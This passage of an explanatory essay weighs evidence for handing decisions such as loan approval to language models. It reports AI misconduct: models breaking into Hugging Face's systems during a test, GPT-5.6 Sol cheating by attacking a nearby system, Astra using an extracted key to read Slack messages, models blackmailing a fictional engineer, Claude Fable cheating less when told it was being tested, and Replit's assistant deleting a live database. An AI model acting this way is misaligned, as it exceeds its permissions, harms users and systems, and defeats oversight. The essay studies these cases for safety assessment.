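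Rates can also drift after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. Some of the variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the standing instructions, but whatever the cause, a rate that a bank measured in January might no longer hold in June.

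Distribution shift can also produce failures that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls to fix weaknesses the incident exposed. It also built a new test in which a model working on extremely hard security problems could cheat by attacking a nearby system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't show Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

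The 55.4% figure shows that a behaviour can be very rare in everyday use but common in one situation. More tests of ordinary requests would have done little to reveal it. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after reports of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Replaying real conversations

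One way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from users' conversations with an existing model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI do this with conversations from which identifying information has been removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the new model's rate of misbehaviour after release, and OpenAI can later compare it with the actual rate.

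They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts cover only some of these kinds. On those, replay was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

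Replay was less impressive when Williams and colleagues compared it with a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. Many rates had barely changed, so the no-change forecast was hard to beat. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and replay had the smaller error in 8 of those.

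Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Replay predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation's software and the software ChatGPT users had. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had reproduced that software perfectly.

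This problem is harder to avoid when a model acts through tools. A realistic test of an assistant that edits files and sends messages needs files to edit and people to write to, but giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools. It could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time of that conversation, and records of earlier tool results. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 was right 88% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, but did no better than chance when it had all of them.

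OpenAI used the same approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

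Astra's 34 cases correspond to about 630 per million tasks, with a range of roughly 430 to 880 from chance alone. The monitor also has a higher severity level for actions that belong to a broader harmful plan, and it flagged none at that level. By the rule of three, the true rate of such cases could still be up to 55 per million tasks, assuming that the monitor would detect them.

Replay alone can't reliably catch the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of one million would miss about nine times out of ten. They suggest oversampling conversations where trouble is likely and correcting for this afterwards, which is again a form of importance sampling. They also recommend keeping tests that deliberately put models in extreme situations, because some of these situations hardly ever occur in ordinary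 conversations.

Most outsiders have no access to a company's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. This is surprisingly good for conversations up to three years old. But both collections consist of chats, and the recent data excluded business accounts and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A bank would do better to replay its own past applications through the new model, although these won't include applicants who change their behaviour once they discover how it responds.

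### Models that recognise tests

Even a test with the right questions may mislead if the model recognises it as a test (called evaluation awareness) and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript of its own work came from a test or from real use. It identified 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, mostly those where people were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

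That experiment measured whether the model could tell the difference when asked. Other measurements look for signs that a model thinks about being tested even when nobody asks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the forum user cheema (2026), reports one such measurement from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during tests of its behaviour and found that in 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%.

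| Model and setting | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, real conversations (Williams and colleagues) | Written reasoning about being tested | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2, tests for misaligned behaviour (Williams and colleagues) | Written reasoning about being tested | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding tasks (OpenAI) | Written reasoning about being tested | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research's tests (OpenAI) | Written reasoning about being tested | 41% to 51% |
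| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits (cheema) | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 43% |

Test awareness is far more common in traditional tests than in real conversations, but the rows use different methods, so they can't be used to tell which model is most aware. Replay reduces the problem without removing it. The original coding sessions behind Astra's replayed tasks, which came from several models, had an awareness rate of only 0.76%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that awareness didn't produce Astra's better result, but written reasoning is an incomplete guide to awareness. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models' awareness was significant and that they didn't always put it into words.

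A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be graded, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing around it is real. AISI could not tell how much Astra's attacks in the simulated challenges depended on a belief that the attacks were harmless. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

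A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always invalidate the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by its surroundings. The test is still a fair guide to what the model would do in real use if a strange request would make it suspicious there too, but not if an unconvincing fake inbox gives the test away.

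The most direct way to measure the effect is to compare a model's behaviour with and without telling it that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this by adding one sentence to a task in which the model could cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The true effect could be larger if the models suspected a test even without the sentence.

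Cheema complains that Anthropic publishes how often awareness affects Claude's choices but gives little or no estimate of how its behaviour changes. Without such an estimate, nobody can convert a failure rate from tests into one for real use. If the fivefold difference that peralice found applied to a bank's 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit of 0.3% would rise to about 1.5%, or 15,000 serious errors in a million applications.

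## How predictable a system must be before a decision is delegated to it

The last premise of the argument against delegation is that we should not give important decisions to something we cannot predict. Taken literally, this would mean a chess player should never trust a chess program, since programs that beat every human often make moves no human expected.

### The chess program

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, analysed this case in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as it did by copying its moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they had to give up predicting its moves. They could still predict that it would try to win and would usually succeed. According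 to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, people become surer of the result and less sure of the next move as a program gets stronger.

Yudkowsky imagines a program called RandomBlue. Before each move, a spectator assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the spectator would expect Deep Blue to beat a strong player and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move is probably better than the spectator realised if Deep Blue made it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

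Two systems can be equally unpredictable move by move and still justify opposite forecasts of the result, so the premise is false as it stands. However, the forecast that Deep Blue will win depends on a known goal, proven skill and a closed setting, and a language model only partly meets these conditions.

Deep Blue's programmers wrote down what counted as winning, but a language model's behaviour comes out of training, so its developers have to infer from tests what it will pursue. Those tests have produced unpleasant surprises, such as models blackmailing a fictional engineer. If the goal is wrong, more skill makes things worse, just as a stronger chess program is more likely to beat you when it plays for the other side. A bank may also struggle to state its own goal, because it wants loans that are profitable, fair and legal, and these aims can conflict.

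Deep Blue's skill was easy to prove because every chess game ends in a clear result. Language models have a similar record in fields where someone can check the answers, such as competition mathematics. With loans, the result may take years to arrive, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Without a good record of results, a loan officer can't tell whether a surprising decision by the model reflects skill, like a move by Deep Blue, or chance, like a move by RandomBlue.

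The setting matters because it limits the unexpected things a system can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A model that can only return "approve", "reject" or "refer" is almost as constrained, unlike one that can send emails, run code and move money. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models went outside the test's bounds and broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

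### Human delegates

People already delegate important decisions to other people, who are not very predictable either. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an experiment at an insurance company in which several underwriters set a premium for the same customer. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% of their average figure. The median difference was 55%, the gap between premiums of $9,500 and $16,700.

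The book also recounts a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average prison term was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. A defendant's sentence therefore depended heavily on which judge decided the case.

Both results compare different people, so they aren't equivalent to running one model twice. In a closer comparison from the book, software developers who estimated the same task on two different days gave times that differed by 71% on average. Some models are much more consistent on repeated tasks, though the tasks were different. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, always assigned the same urgency to simulated patients it had rated as about equally at risk.

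Unpredictability alone is not a reason to refuse to delegate a decision, since many underwriters and judges are unpredictable too. But institutions have had centuries to adapt to human error, and models differ from people in three ways that make it risky to assume the same arrangements will work for them.

People who make high-stakes decisions can be held accountable for them. A judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the sentence. An underwriter knows they can be fired for carelessness. A bank can't punish a model, so it has to make some person answerable for the model's decisions. That person needs enough information and authority to change how the bank uses the model.

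Human errors are also more familiar. A tired loan officer may misread a figure, but will hardly ever reverse a decision because of an extra line break. Managers can guess from experience which tasks a new employee will find hard, and someone who has passed a difficult exam can usually do the easy exercises. Humanity's First Exam showed that this inference is less safe with models.

The third difference is that decisions made by the same model are less independent than decisions made by different people. When one loan officer misjudges an application, an officer at another bank may well judge it correctly. If both banks use the same model, the second bank may just repeat the first one's mistake.

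### One error in many places

Suppose each of five banks has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a creditworthy applicant who applies to all of them. The chance that all five reject the applicant is about 3 in 10 million if their errors are independent, but 5% if they use one model whose error depends only on the application. Real banks would give the model different instructions and data, so the true figure would lie between the two.

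Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice tests with three wrong options per question. When two models both got a question wrong, they would have chosen the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. They did so considerably more often, and one pair of closely related models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. As competition makes models more accurate, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike.

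In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often prompted by an attractive wrong option.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the loss of independence as a number. Nine models classified about 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation:

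effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one.

Average correlation can still understate how often every model fails on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that this rate matters more, and proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine it. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while an estimate based on the correlations between pairs gave 2.3%.

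With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be between about 3% and 8%. Some of the 17 may also have had wrong answer keys, which would cause correct answers from any model to be marked wrong. Still, the models tested included the strongest of mid-2026, and switching between them would not have helped a buyer on those problems.

### Limiting how often and how badly things go wrong

A bank doesn't need to foresee each decision any more than a fire insurer needs to foresee which houses will burn. It needs good evidence that harmful outcomes will be rare enough for how harmful they are. One way to write this requirement is

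P(loss ≥ L) ≤ ε(L)

Here L is a size of loss, and ε(L) is the highest probability of losing L or more that the bank will accept. The limit gets stricter as the loss grows. A bank might accept a 5% chance of losing $1,000 or more on a decision, but only a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $100,000 or more. The requirement places no condition on the model's exact wording or overall accuracy.

The more accurate system can even have the higher expected loss, which is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by the loss it causes, added up over all kinds of error. In the made-up example below, System B makes a fifth as many errors as System A, but a tenth of its errors cause very large losses.

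| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Minor errors, costing $1,000 each | 5% of decisions | 0.9% of decisions |
| Severe errors, costing $200,000 each | None | 0.1% of decisions |
| Expected loss per decision | $50 | $209 |

System B is more accurate but costs about four times as much. A short trial would probably not reveal this. In 500 test decisions, System B has a 61% chance of making no severe errors, and its average loss would then be around $9, far below System A's. The bank would have to estimate the rate of severe errors separately, using the methods for rare failures.

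The ranking also depends on the limits the bank sets. If a rule limits the loss from any one decision to $20,000, System B becomes the better choice because its expected loss falls to $29, even though the model hasn't changed.

Expected loss isn't enough to decide whether to delegate when a single failure could be ruinous. A guaranteed loss of $50 per decision and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million per decision have the same expected value. A small bank might absorb the $50 losses but go bankrupt from a single $50 million loss, so it needs a separate limit on the worst losses.

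### What an average advantage establishes

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 shows how much an impressive average can contribute to this kind of assessment. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, diagnoses patients step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it uses a simulated panel of experts to choose questions and tests and to revise its working diagnosis.

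Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the simulation in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the research. They converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, and another model with access to the full file answers questions and reports test results. If someone orders a test that the original article doesn't mention, that model invents a plausible result. A separate model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct.

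EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the new results.

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Chance can't explain a 47-point gap across 304 complex cases, so MAI-DxO was clearly better than the participating doctors at finding the diagnosis within the simulation. Those doctors were generalists working alone. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the comparison did not include teams of specialists, who might handle such cases in a hospital.

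The accuracy scores don't measure how severe the errors are. On the scale that Nori and colleagues describe, a 3 means the right general type of disease with a major error, while a 1 means a diagnosis that would probably lead to harmful care, and both count as wrong. MAI-DxO missed 17% of the complex cases and the doctors with reference works missed 64%, so its misses would have to be 3.8 times as harmful on average to cancel its advantage. For the emergency cases, the figure is about 2.7. The result is good evidence in MAI-DxO's favour because these ratios are large, but only data on the misses could rule them out.

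MAI-DxO's higher average accuracy doesn't make the doctors redundant either. They were right in 36% of cases and MAI-DxO was wrong in 17%, so the share of cases in which a doctor would be right and MAI-DxO wrong could be anything from 0% to 17%. If it were 17%, a doctor who recognised those cases could prevent all of the system's errors. If it were 0%, a doctor who overruled the system would only do harm.

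The simulation also did not follow any patient through treatment. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

### Measuring reliability separately

If average success is not enough, testers need other measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and applies them to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools.

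| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost |
| Robustness | Whether success survives rewording, changed data formats and faulty tools |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

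They score the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its probability of success. The score is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so unlike pass^k, it doesn't reward success. Of the two models with the same 90% average compared earlier, Model B would score 0.64, and Model A would score 1 because it always fails the same questions.

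Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The agents attempted each task five times.

Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on some runs and failed on others, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many did worse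 when the instructions were reworded.

Calibration improved noticeably, but good calibration alone doesn't help users find the failures. An agent that gives 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. To be useful for finding failures, confidence has to be higher on the tasks where the agent succeeds. Agents generally got better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models had got worse. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

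The evidence has several weaknesses. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so each of the remaining 26 counts for almost 4 percentage points. Each benchmark used one set of supporting software, and another might have produced different results. A language model judged the safety violations. The agents ran at temperature zero where possible, which may make them look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The study predates the newest models of late 2026.

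One could also object in principle that a sufficiently accurate agent is automatically reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two equally accurate agents may fail in very different ways.

They conclude that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion from a coding assistant is a nuisance when a programmer reviews it, but the same error can cause damage directly when an agent acts on it and nobody checks the action first. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks might therefore be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. This is a sound rule for agents that issue refunds or change databases, but the requirement should also depend on how much harm an error does. A program that chooses background music without supervision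 can fail on 10% of its choices because a bad song does little harm.

### Aviation and the law

Aviation sets a far stricter limit for its worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

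Engineers divide an aircraft into parts, estimate how each can fail, and add backups so that several parts must fail together to cause a catastrophe. Regulators also require flight-critical software to run deterministically. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, so a bank can copy aviation's safety limits more easily than its way of proving that a system meets them. Engineers can still test the software around the model in the ordinary way, including a rule that blocks every loan above $20,000 regardless of the model's output.

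The EU's AI Act sets a less exact standard. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness generally count as high-risk.

The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't require identical outputs, so a model that words each rejection letter differently could comply. It is less clear how many decisions could change with the phrasing of an application before the system stopped performing consistently. Under the Act, passed in 2024, this requirement was to apply to credit assessment from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

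### Restricting and reversing actions

The most dependable remedies limit the harm a bad output can do. A bank can give the model a short list of permitted actions, cap the size of the loans it may approve, and deny it access to the payment system. These limits make the model more like a chess program, which can only make legal moves.

Such limits work only if other software enforces them. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An instruction is part of the model's context, and the model may or may not follow it. The assistant couldn't have deleted the database if it had lacked permission to do so. Restrictions can't prevent every harm, because a model limited to "approve" and "reject" can still reject the wrong people.

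Making actions reversible limits the remaining damage. A bank could hold each payment for a day or keep a copy of every record the model changes. This helps only if somebody notices the error in time. If staff catch 80% of System B's severe errors during the delay and cancel those payments at no cost, its expected loss falls from $209 to $49 per decision, slightly below System A's. Some decisions, such as urgent medical treatment, can't be delayed.

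### Deferral and human review

A model can also pass difficult cases to a person, and the costs determine when it should. If a review costs $50 and an undetected error costs $10,000, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%, assuming that the reviewer always finds the error. The model's confidence estimates must then distinguish a 0.2% chance of error from a 1% chance, which is much finer than distinguishing 60% confidence from 90%. Confidence must also be lower on the cases the model gets wrong, because errors made with high confidence are not sent for review. Progress on this has been uneven.

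Human review reduces the error rate in proportion to the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a model is wrong on 2% of applications and a reviewer catches half of the errors, 1% of applications are still decided wrongly. The share that reviewers catch may not be close to 100%. In the study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, people often accepted plausible wrong answers. A reviewer who has just approved 200 sound decisions may also not read the next one carefully.

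A bank can measure the share by slipping applications with known errors into the queue. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. The bank should use errors like those the model makes, since reviewers may be good at spotting missing signatures but poor at spotting a well-written argument from a false premise.

### Voting and second opinions

Taking the majority answer of several runs reduces variance but leaves bias alone. With five independent runs that are each right 90% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

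10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99.1%

If a model with 90% accuracy makes the same errors every time it is run, taking a majority vote across several runs leaves its accuracy at 90%. Most models are somewhere between this and making fully independent errors on each run. Suppose a model is always wrong on 5% of applications and makes independent errors on the rest, with an overall accuracy of 90%. A majority vote across five runs would raise its accuracy to 94.9%, and no number of runs could raise it above 95%.

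Votes from different models have the same kind of ceiling. On the maths problems that Chen used, no vote among the 67 models could have scored above 94.8%, because none of them answered the rest correctly. Votes often fall well short of the ceiling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. A law firm would have done better to use the best single model, which scored 90.5%. Chen also tried four programs that pick a model for each question, and they gained little or nothing over the best single model.

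A second model can also act as a checker that raises an alarm when it disagrees. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

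Suppose a loan model accepts 10% of false statements about income and a checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false statements. If the loan model also accepts every false statement that the checker accepts, the figure is 5%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, reading each model's judgments from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the loan example, that would reduce the rate only from 2.9% to 2.2%. In the experiments, the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate checker is therefore likely to help more than one from a different company.

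They also propose a check that works without known answers. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is more. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the data. It misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. A bank could ask both models whether an applicant's income is enough to cover the repayments and, separately, whether it is too low. To catch the consistent errors, it would still need to compare some of the answers with the applicant's payslips.
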